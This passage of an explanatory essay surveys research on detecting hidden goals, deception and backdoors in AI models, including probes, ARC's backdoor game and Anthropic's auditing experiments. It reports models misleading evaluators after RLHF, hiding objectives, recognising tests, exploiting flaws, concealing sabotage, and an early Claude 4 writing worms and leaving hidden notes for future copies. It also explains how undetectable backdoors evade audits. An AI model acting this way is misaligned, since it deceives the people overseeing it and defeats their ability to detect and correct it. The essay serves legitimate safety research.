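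The Fanatic scored about 10 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. Such an extreme score probably means that its activations were unlike any of the examples used to build the probe, in which case the score isn't reliable evidence of either honesty or deception.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some misaligned models are impossible to detect. It uses a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without a secret key. If such a function determines when a model misbehaves, no efficient method can predict which inputs will trigger the misbehavior better than by guessing. Such a method could also distinguish the function's results from truly random ones, which cryptographers believe is impossible.

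The proof doesn't depend on what the model believes, so it would protect a liar with such a trigger just as well as a fanatic. It doesn't apply to the trained Fanatic, because almost anyone can recognise a question about losing weight. It also assumes that a tester can only query the model. A probe examines the model's internal state, which must register whether the trigger is present before the model can act on it. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to this case would need a further cryptographic assumption, and leaves the extension as a conjecture. The model in the proof also misbehaves on half of all inputs, so ten ordinary prompts would expose it 99.9% of the time.

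Haralambiev's broader claim, that ordinary training pushes models from lying towards fanaticism, therefore has little support from either the proof or the experiments. A more modest conclusion is that two models can behave almost identically and still give different readings on the same probe, because they learned the behaviour in different ways. This conclusion doesn't depend on cryptography or on what the models believe. Szablewski and colleagues provide much better evidence for it, with more models and closely matched behaviour rates.

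The Fanatic would be easy to catch by other means, since it writes out its reasons for being hostile. But if probes depend on inner conflict, they would also miss the cleaning robot, which has no opinion about whether collecting dust is right.

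## A formal game in which neither result carries over simply

When a detector succeeds or fails on a trained model, it is often hard to tell which peculiarity of how the backdoor was planted explains the result. A mathematical model of backdoors makes this easier because researchers can change its explicit assumptions one at a time. In 2024, researchers at the Alignment Research Center published such a model in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can nearly always detect certain backdoors, and that a defender with realistic computing power sometimes can't do better than guessing. They were motivated by deceptive alignment but doubted that either result would apply to it directly.

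### Backdoors that inspection cannot reveal

The game responds to an earlier, bleaker result. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a model for approving loans. The model works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever decision it wants by making a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

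One way to do this is to add a digital signature check to the model. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing would turn up an application that passes the check, although someone who examined the model's workings might notice it. In a second construction, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even an auditor with all the weights and training data can't feasibly distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

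The proof for the second construction covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later proved a similar result for a different kind of backdoor in a class of deep networks. That result holds even against detectors with unlimited computing power.

In all these results, the auditor examines a model without a particular input. Goldwasser and colleagues found that a defender can do better once an application arrives. The defender can add random noise to the application several times and average the model's answers. This cancels the company's change if that change is small compared with the noise and honest decisions vary smoothly. The Alignment Research Center's game also gives the defender an input, as a monitor would have while the model was in use.

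### The game

The functions in the game stand for models and answer only yes or no. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from an agreed class, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but it can differ on at most a share ε of inputs.
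4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a new random input, or *f*\* and the trigger. The defender has the function's full description, can run it on random inputs, and must say which pair it is.

In the analogy with deceptive alignment, *f* is a cooperative model, *f*\* is a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

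The random draw of the trigger in step 2 gives the defender a chance. Suppose each function in the class accepts exactly one of a million equally likely passwords. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick two passwords at random, let *f* accept the first and *f*\* the second, and make the first password the trigger. The functions would differ on only two passwords in a million. Whichever pair the defender received, it would almost always be a function that accepts one random password, together with another random password that the function rejects, so the defender could not tell the two cases apart.

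Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose *f* before the trigger is drawn. The trigger will almost certainly be a password that *f* rejects, so *f*\* has to accept it. The defender can then win nearly every time by reporting a backdoor whenever the function accepts the password supplied with it.

### When the defender wins

The first theorem covers a defender with unlimited computing power, who can win with near certainty if and only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. With the best strategy, the chance of losing grows roughly in proportion to *d* × ε, until the defender does no better than guessing.

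The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, a lender's rules might approve a loan if the applicant's credit score reaches some cut-off. With one applicant, a suitable cut-off can produce either answer. With two, no cut-off approves the lower score and refuses the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. If each rule can also make an exception for one score, the VC dimension rises to 3. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

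The defender wins with a strategy that the Alignment Research Center calls "distillation plus ensembling". The defender trains several new functions, each on a different sample of the suspect function's answers (distillation), then takes a majority vote among them (ensembling). If the vote disagrees with the suspect function about the input in question, the defender flags that input.

Suppose credit scores run from 1 to 1,000 and are all equally likely. The original function approves scores of 500 or more. The backdoored function does the same but also approves 137, the trigger, so ε is one in a thousand. The defender receives the backdoored function and the score 137. To make each copy, the defender draws 50 random scores and finds a simple cut-off that fits the function's outputs on them.

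A sample of 50 includes 137 only about 5% of the time. Copies trained on samples without 137 learn a cut-off near 500 and refuse it, although the suspect function approved it. Even if every copy trained on 137 approved it, the chance that such copies would make up a majority of the 21 is less than one in a billion. The defender therefore raises the alarm. If the defender had been given the original function and a score of 640, the copies would have agreed with the function. Errors are likely only for scores close to 500, where the copies may misplace the cut-off.

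The example also shows why ε has to be small compared with 1/*d*. A more flexible class has a larger *d*, and the defender needs more examples to learn a function from it. But every additional example increases the chance of including an input on which the backdoored function gives the wrong answer. If ε is too large, any sample big enough to learn from may include such an input.

### Why the winning strategy may not transfer

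The theorem at first seems encouraging about deceptive alignment, because any deception that survived training would probably be rare enough to meet the theorem's condition. Assuming that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, if a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on more than about 1/*d* of inputs, training would often encounter the differences and remove them.

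The Alignment Research Center nevertheless thinks the strategy is unlikely to transfer. The copies in the loan example were safe because the trigger was an arbitrary score that most samples missed. A deceptive model's trigger would instead depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it was in training. That trigger might also be unlike anything in the training data, and the theorem guarantees only that the copies do well on inputs from the same distribution as their samples.

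Retraining could also recreate the emergent goal. If ordinary training produced one model that behaved well for deceptive reasons, training new models to behave the same way might produce more of them. They would all misbehave on the trigger, so the vote would match the suspect model's output and the defender would detect nothing. The centre's researchers conclude that their strategy "appears to be exploiting the flaw in our analogy".

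They have similar doubts about other forms of regularisation, which here means replacing a strange function with a more normal one that behaves almost identically. The paper proves that one alternative, sampling from functions close to the suspect one, works nearly as well in the game. But a deceptive model may not be strange in this sense. If it behaves well because it pursues a goal through general reasoning, regularisation might favour that reasoning over a collection of narrower habits.

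### When the attacker wins

The defender's strategy in the first theorem can take exponential time, which makes it impractical for large problems. The second theorem limits the defender to polynomial time, so the running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a class is efficiently learnable, a polynomial-time version of distillation plus ensembling still works. But the theorem shows that no polynomial-time defence works for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates about as expressive as neural networks.

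The attacker can choose two circuits that differ only on the trigger. Even when the defender has both the trigger and the complete backdoored circuit, it can do only negligibly better than random guessing. With unlimited computing power, the same defender would win easily because ε is so small.

The theorem assumes that two cryptographic tools exist, one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from.

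Every practical method would miss such a backdoor, so a method's failure to find one is almost no evidence about how well it would detect emergent goals. The backdoor also requires an attacker who can specify the whole function, and the Alignment Research Center thinks anything so precise is rather unlikely to arise from ordinary training.

Even deliberate data poisoning may be unable to plant the pseudorandom trigger from Haralambiev's proof. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can convey the rule for recognising a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

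To test the argument, Kaneko trained four language models to recognise secret patterns in sequences of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggers and an easy rule about a single position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy. Models that the defender trained to recognise the rule scored 85–93%. With a harder rule involving all 16 positions, both groups scored about 50%, no better than chance. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

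This result is reassuring only to a defender who has examples of the trigger, and someone auditing a model for an unknown backdoor has none. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. But the result shows how much the cryptographic backdoors depend on attackers who can do more than label data.

The Alignment Research Center still takes a looser form of obfuscation seriously. Nobody deliberately scrambles an ordinary neural network, but researchers still find most of its workings obscure. A hidden goal could be hard to find for the same reason. We can't infer how hard from the theorem, because it concerns the worst case, and the obscurity of real networks is a practical difficulty that better tools may reduce.

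### Two defences that might transfer

The centre's first hope is for what it calls mechanistic defences, which examine how a function computes its answer. The paper proves that one such defence works for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a final answer.

Suppose every input is equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 end points, and the original and backdoored trees differ on fewer than one input in 2^40 (about a trillion). A backdoored tree has to ask many questions to single out so few inputs, so the defender can raise the alarm whenever the tree needs more than 20 questions for the input it is given. The original tree needs more than 20 for less than 0.05% of inputs, and the defender misses the trigger no more often than that. The defender doesn't have to train any copies or run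 the tree on any other input.

A mechanistic defence against deceptive alignment would look for the process by which a model works out whether it is in training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* argues that a method able to spot this process "should transfer well". Such a method would detect part of what makes the model deceptive, not a side effect of how somebody planted a backdoor.

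So far this is mostly a hope, because few mechanistic defences exist. An obvious approach is to look for unusual activity in a function's individual parts, but Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula on which this fails. On the trigger, every gate receives a combination of inputs that it also receives at least one time in eight on random data. The backdoor becomes visible only when someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

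The second hope is that access to the training process will help. The attacker's construction in the second theorem uses a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could easily detect the trigger. A developer has no key. In an October 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center instead suggested studying the training data and the model during training to see when backdoor-like behaviour appears. Neither theorem shows that this would work for an emergent goal. The centre proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations, as an analogy for watching a model train.

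### Which assumption did the work

In the Alignment Research Center's game, the attacker chooses the data distribution and chance chooses the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) reached different conclusions in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by reversing this assumption, letting nature determine the data and the attacker choose the input. They proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

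The paper's example is a program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, ask for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask for the sum of the two results. Each question now looks random, so it will probably miss the faulty sums. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never learns whether the program had a fault. The method requires knowing that addition can be split up in this way, and nobody knows how to split up "behave cooperatively" like that.

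Both successes and failures at detecting planted backdoors can therefore depend on a feature that emergent goals lack. Distillation plus ensembling needs a random trigger, and the undetectable circuit needs an attacker with cryptographic tools. Readers of a proof can find such a feature by checking where the proof uses each assumption. Researchers testing a detector on real models have to vary how they plant the behaviour and see whether the result changes.

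## Detectors tried on behaviour nobody planted

A test on planted behaviour can't show directly how a detector would do on behaviour that nobody planted, however much researchers vary the planting. A few teams have tried detectors on unplanted behaviour, or on models that a developer was about to release. The best-known comparison comes from a study of language models trained to win people's approval.

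### Training for approval

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the language model may learn to produce them.

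*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, with access to the story, to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

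For the stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two easiest official tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows the effect on the evaluators' judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
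|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

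Nobody had trained these models to mislead people, so testing a detector on them was a rare chance to see how it handled unplanted behaviour. Wen and colleagues chose the method behind Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, which had reached an AUROC of 99.3%. To help it, they added a small neural network, tried many settings and layers, and reported the best score. The method still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own model it was "not much better than random guessing".

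That is about as badly as a detector can do, but the two tests differed in more than whether the behaviour was planted. The sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behaviour, while a model trained for approval may have no such switch, because it can argue as convincingly for a wrong answer as for a right one.

The labels are also a problem. The probe had to separate wrong answers from right ones, and a model can be wrong without "knowing" it. Imagine a perfect detector of knowing deception, and suppose that a model represents its answer as false in only 10% of the cases where it is wrong. The detector would rank those cases above every right answer, but it could only guess about the other 90%:

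AUROC = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55

On this test, a perfect deception detector would look almost useless.

The models probably often couldn't have known the right answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the study's code and found what they consider major bugs. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–89% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the model being trained learned to give the same letter, "A" or "B", about 98% of the time.

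They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. That trade-off also disappeared when they kept the newer model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories, so the original result seems fragile. However, they examined only one of the three set-ups this way and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of its task descriptions cut short.

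Chandna and colleagues think the misleading behaviour may be closer to something the researchers induced than to something that emerges from standard training. Wen and colleagues reply, in the same post, that they never prompted, trained or rewarded a model to deceive people. They also say real judges often lack the time to check a long source, and that intention is a matter of degree.

This dispute matters a great deal for estimating how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but less for comparing planted and unplanted behaviour. Even if the shortened stories were a mistake, nobody planted the resulting behaviour, and an emergent hidden goal could easily start with a mistake in training. The missing information is a more serious problem, because if a model never had the facts it needed to recognise its answer as wrong, no probe could find that recognition in its activations.

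The study is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's method is not a general detector of misleading answers, but much weaker evidence that the method would miss a model that knew the truth and hid it.

### Triggers that were already in the pictures

People can usually check a photograph's label by looking at the photograph, so testers don't have to guess what a network had learned. Casper and colleagues' fork trojan used a trigger that occurs naturally in photographs. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for such triggers in two large collections, ImageNet and Open Images.

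Wenger and colleagues turned each collection into a graph in which each point is a kind of object and each line shows how many photographs contain both objects it connects. An object that often appears alongside many others, such as jeans, is a promising trigger. They then picked a set of those other objects that seldom appear with each other, so that a network wouldn't confuse one of them with the trigger. For jeans in Open Images, the set included guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses.

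The researchers created a backdoor by relabelling the photographs that contained the trigger and training a network on the result. On Open Images, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's chosen label to 68% of photographs with the trigger. They classified 72% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 79% for networks without a backdoor.

Four well-known defences did badly, on average, across six of these datasets.

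| Defence | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Possible triggers, which it reconstructs | Found the attacker's label in 16% of networks |
| Activation Clustering | Groups in the network's activations | Identified 9.7% of poisoned pictures |
| Spectral Signatures | Statistical outliers in the activations | Identified 65% of poisoned pictures |
| STRIP | Changes in the answer when the picture is disturbed | Identified 4% of poisoned pictures |

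Even the 65% was of little use, because when Wenger and colleagues removed the pictures that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the network, the attack's success fell by only 4% on average.

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), tested these defences on face recognition, using objects that volunteers wore as triggers. The defences failed there too, mainly because they work only if poisoned and clean pictures produce different activity inside the network, which wasn't the case with real objects.

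These backdoors are only partly "natural", because the trigger was already in the pictures but the researchers still planted the response to it. The results show how much worse detection can get when one artificial feature, the pasted pattern, is missing. An emergent goal would also lack the false labels.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) planted no backdoors. They downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched for fixed changes to an input that would reliably produce a wrong answer. Every model had at least one such weakness. In one image classifier, a patch covering less than 1% of the picture caused 94% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of test reviews.

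Tao and colleagues' detectors found 315 of these natural backdoors in total, while existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65, or 21%. Some ability to detect planted backdoors evidently does carry over to unplanted ones. But the true share of natural backdoors that the scanners can find could be higher or lower than 21%, because the 315 are only those that Tao and colleagues' detectors could find. Some of the 315 also involved patterns that change from picture to picture, which the older scanners can hardly handle even when planted. For those backdoors, the low score is little evidence that being unplanted made them harder to find.

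The study also makes the false-positive rates reported for backdoor scanners harder to interpret. A test on planted backdoors would normally count any alarm about a model without one as a mistake. If nearly every ordinary model has weaknesses that work like backdoors, some of those alarms may be correct.

These image classifiers don't have goals, though, even when they respond to a patch. Tao and colleagues trace the weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. The audits that developers run on their own language models come closer to testing for hidden goals.

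### From test models to products

Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a language model that the company trained to have a hidden, undesired objective so that it could practise audits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tried a new tool on such a model and also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

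The tool translates activations into English. One copy of the model under study turns an activation into a short text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. On the model with planted misbehaviour, AI agents with the tool were better at finding the root cause than agents using other methods, and they could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the misbehaviour.

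In the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool helped explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian appeared repeatedly in the translated activations. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the idea appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

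This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. This finding is better confirmed than most findings about unplanted behaviour, because anyone with access to the data can look at the faulty examples.

But the behaviour was never hidden. Anyone who read the transcripts could see the Russian, and a simple search for examples whose prompts and answers were in different languages would probably have found the cause. The tool suggested where to look, which saves time in an audit but doesn't show that the tool can discover a problem with no visible symptoms.

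Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a conversation as a test without saying so, which means that reading its answers couldn't have revealed it. A deceptively aligned model would need to recognise tests, so this unspoken recognition matters for safety even in a model with no hidden goal.

It is also much harder to confirm. The researchers couldn't compare the readings with the model's actual beliefs, so they checked whether the readings changed as expected. Signs of test awareness appeared more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. These checks support the finding, but a tool that detected only contrived writing would probably pass them too, and a model might represent a prompt as odd without representing it as a test.

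The tool also makes things up. For example, it might name a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its general themes are more reliable than its details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring words. They also tested whether the explanations correspond to something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to say "mouse", converted it back into an activation and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

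Anthropic has since used the same approach on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities and risks), the translated activations showed unspoken awareness of being tested in about 6.5% of audit turns. The summary also describes an early version of the model exploiting a flaw with a trick that the model called "sneaky". Sparse autoencoder features associated with malware and software vulnerabilities were active at the time. These features helped to characterise the episode, but the word "sneaky" would already have given a reader grounds for suspicion.

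Testers have found some of the most alarming behaviour in production models without any access to the models' internals. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes results from tests that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran on an early Claude 4 model. The model tried to write self-spreading worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though the prompts invited the kind of reasoning that leads to such actions. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. The results left Anthropic somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model it tested except o3.

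In this record, nobody has yet shown that the more elaborate tools can find a serious hidden goal in a production model that simpler methods would miss. This doesn't prove that simpler methods are better at finding hidden goals. Behavioural tests can find only problems that affect behaviour during the test, so a list of their successes leaves out any problem that stayed hidden.

A clean result from those tools is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs (maps of how internal features influence one another) and sparse autoencoders. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had about as little misaligned behaviour as its predecessor but was better at concealing sabotage. However, activation oracles usually missed the quirks trained into Szablewski and colleagues' small models, and nobody knows how often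 they would miss an unplanted goal in a model like Opus 4.6.

Agreement between methods helps only if they don't all tend to miss the same problems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later audit, points out that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as the one they evaluated. The translation tool raises a similar concern, since both halves begin as copies of the model under study. The faulty training examples are more convincing because their existence doesn't depend on a model's assessment.

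### Why there are so few fair comparisons

Detectors can do far worse on unplanted behaviour than on planted behaviour. One probe went from near-perfect to little better than guessing, and scanners found 65 of 315 natural backdoors. These results don't show how large the drop usually is. To measure that, researchers would need to test the same detector on planted and unplanted versions of the same behaviour, with equally reliable labels for both.

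*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. The researchers want to detect *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector for this, they need some cases they can confidently call deceptive and others they can confidently call honest.

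Smith and colleagues describe a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may just have acquired a harsher style for some nationalities. Habit would be the likelier explanation if the model kept writing this way when it plainly no longer got past the monitor.

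Role-play also makes it harder to decide whether a model is lying. In one benchmark scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who assures the President that some documents are secure, despite evidence of a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions ("I snap to attention"), as though it were writing fiction. The benchmark would count this answer as dishonest, but we don't usually consider acting to be lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

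A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie.

They consider five ways around these problems:

- **Detecting known falsehoods.** This avoids having to establish an intention to deceive, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and role-play remains ambiguous.
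- **Using the model's written reasoning as the label.** A model that writes out a plan to deceive is easy to label. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise the written plan, and it could miss a model that deceives without writing one.
- **Training a known belief into a model.** Researchers must then check that the model really holds the belief. If they also train it to hide the belief, this becomes harder to check.
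- **Studying deception in realistic settings.** A model's actions can reveal more than its words, but realistic cases also have more possible explanations. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in such settings.
- **Hoping that a detector trained on simple deception will generalise.** It might, but without confirmed cases of strategic deception nobody can test whether it has.

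Smith and colleagues think that a model which learns to sound convincing to an automated grader has probably acquired a reflex, so Wen and colleagues' models are not a clear test of strategic deception either. If so, the probe that failed on these models was tested on something other than its target, much like a probe for thoughts about training that finds nothing in a simple backdoor.

Their argument is strongest for strategic deception, where the label depends on beliefs and intentions. Other unplanted problems are easier to confirm. If a cleaning robot has learned to collect dust, its owner can put a potted plant in front of it and watch what it does. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest building detectors for something observable in language models, such as a model altering tests so that it can pass them. They consider this a useful target that is much harder to fake, though detecting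 it isn't the same as detecting strategic deception.

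## What makes a success informative

Researchers have confirmed so few hidden goals that nobody planted that they will have to keep testing most detectors on planted ones. Passing such a test can still be good evidence that a method would find unplanted goals, if methods that would miss them usually fail the test.

A well-designed test removes reasons why an incapable method might pass. In the earlier imaginary example, 60 of 100 methods passed, but only ten of those could find emergent goals. Suppose that 20 of the other fifty passed because they raise the alarm about every model, 25 because they recognise the traces of one planting recipe, and five by luck. If the testers add clean models, the 20 fail, and the share of passing methods that are capable rises from one in six to one in four. If the testers also add models made with a new recipe, the 25 fail too, and ten of the remaining fifteen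 are capable.

### Ruling out other reasons for a pass

The sandbagging games show why a test needs clean models. After phase one, the blue team correctly suspected Oak, but it suspected the clean models about as strongly. Without them for comparison, its suspicion of Oak would have looked like stronger evidence of detection than it was. Ideally, the clean models should have had some extra training on harmless material, because otherwise a method that only detects extra training could pass.

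Finding a planted backdoor is more informative when the auditors don't know the answer in advance. Auditors who know it can, without meaning to cheat, choose the prompt, layer or threshold that leads to it, so their success may come more from hindsight than from the method.

Developers usually have some models with planted backdoors to practise on, and they may end up with a detection tool that works only on models made the same way. Testers can rule this out by withholding at least one planting method until development is over.

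A mediocre method and an excellent one can both score 100% if every planted backdoor is easy to find. A test that runs from easy to very hard shows where each method stops working. A simple baseline also helps, as the edge detector did in the image-classifier benchmark. If the baseline can do the task, a more sophisticated tool's success is little evidence that the tool adds anything.

Testers who compare planting methods should also make sure the models show the planted behaviour at similar rates, as Szablewski and colleagues did. Otherwise a detector may seem to work on a realistic planting method only because that method produced a stronger behaviour.

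Testers should not give auditors the version of the model saved just before the backdoor was planted, unless real auditors would have something equivalent, because comparing the two versions isolates exactly what the planting changed. To imitate a developer's audit, testers could instead provide the version saved before the whole stage of training that included the planting.

### Three teams out of four

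*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a test Anthropic ran with blind auditors in 2025. A red team gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of pleasing the reward models used in RLHF.

The red team invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have. One was that they score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and another was that they score answers lower for telling people to see a doctor. The red team trained the model on synthetic documents describing all 52 flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also trained the model not to reveal this behavior when questioned.

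A model with this training might have acquired 47 habits and no objective, in which case a successful audit would show only that auditors can find habits. The red team therefore checked whether the model would exploit the other five flaws, and it did so much more often than before. It also exploited new flaws described only in a news article in its prompt. The effect was weaker when the article described the preferences of another group, such as mathematicians.

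Four blue teams then investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. The plan was to give them about a day to look for anything concerning, then up to two days to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the supposed flaws in reward models and identify more than 90% of the flaws.

| Team | Access | Route to the objective | Researcher-hours |
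|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilling and sparse autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling, then searching the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of these features was also active on the synthetic documents about reward models.

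Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits, such as suddenly recommending a film. It found features that were active when the model abruptly changed the subject. It also used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team then put the habits it had found into one prompt, and the eighth most active feature led it to the documents.

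Team 3 had the model's weights but used only its outputs. The team began the model's answers with what looked like a private note about what the model should not mention. Some of the continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study that the red team had made up. The team was planning to search the data for these words when a search for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional person, turned up one of the model-written documents. The model that wrote them had overused the name. Marks and colleagues think Team 3 would have succeeded without this accident.

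Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But without the training data, the team could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit directly. Its failure makes the other teams' success more informative, because it shows that questioning the model was not enough to reveal its hidden goal.

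The other three teams succeeded by finding documents that described the flaws outright. Such documents appeared in about one in 10,000 of the text sequences the teams received from the earliest stage of training. An emergent goal might arise without any such document, which Marks and colleagues list among the game's main limitations.

The researchers later found that Team 1's result did not require a sparse autoencoder. They gave the same sentence to a small, freely available model that searches text by meaning, and one of the synthetic documents came 20th in the results. This search never used the model under audit, so it could not have uncovered anything hidden inside that model. Sparse autoencoders worked in some cases where the search failed, such as when the researchers started with an actual recipe containing chocolate instead of a description of the habit. But by then they knew what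 they were looking for, and they call for more blind experiments.

The organisers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders. But on the first day, a researcher in New York solved the game before most of the team in California was awake, so the organisers split the team to let the others continue. The 1.5 hours is therefore the fastest result from a larger group, selected after the fact.

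Three of the four teams succeeded, but all four examined the same model, so "three out of four" is not a detection rate. The game provides only one example of a hidden objective being detected. It included no clean model, so it can't show how often these teams would have reported a hidden objective that wasn't there. It does show that people who did not know the answer could trace strange behaviour to a common cause when they had training data that explicitly described that cause.

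### Fifty-six models and an artificial auditor

Human auditors can't repeat the same auditing game, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. This let them run each audit many times and compare tools. Their main collection has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Another is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

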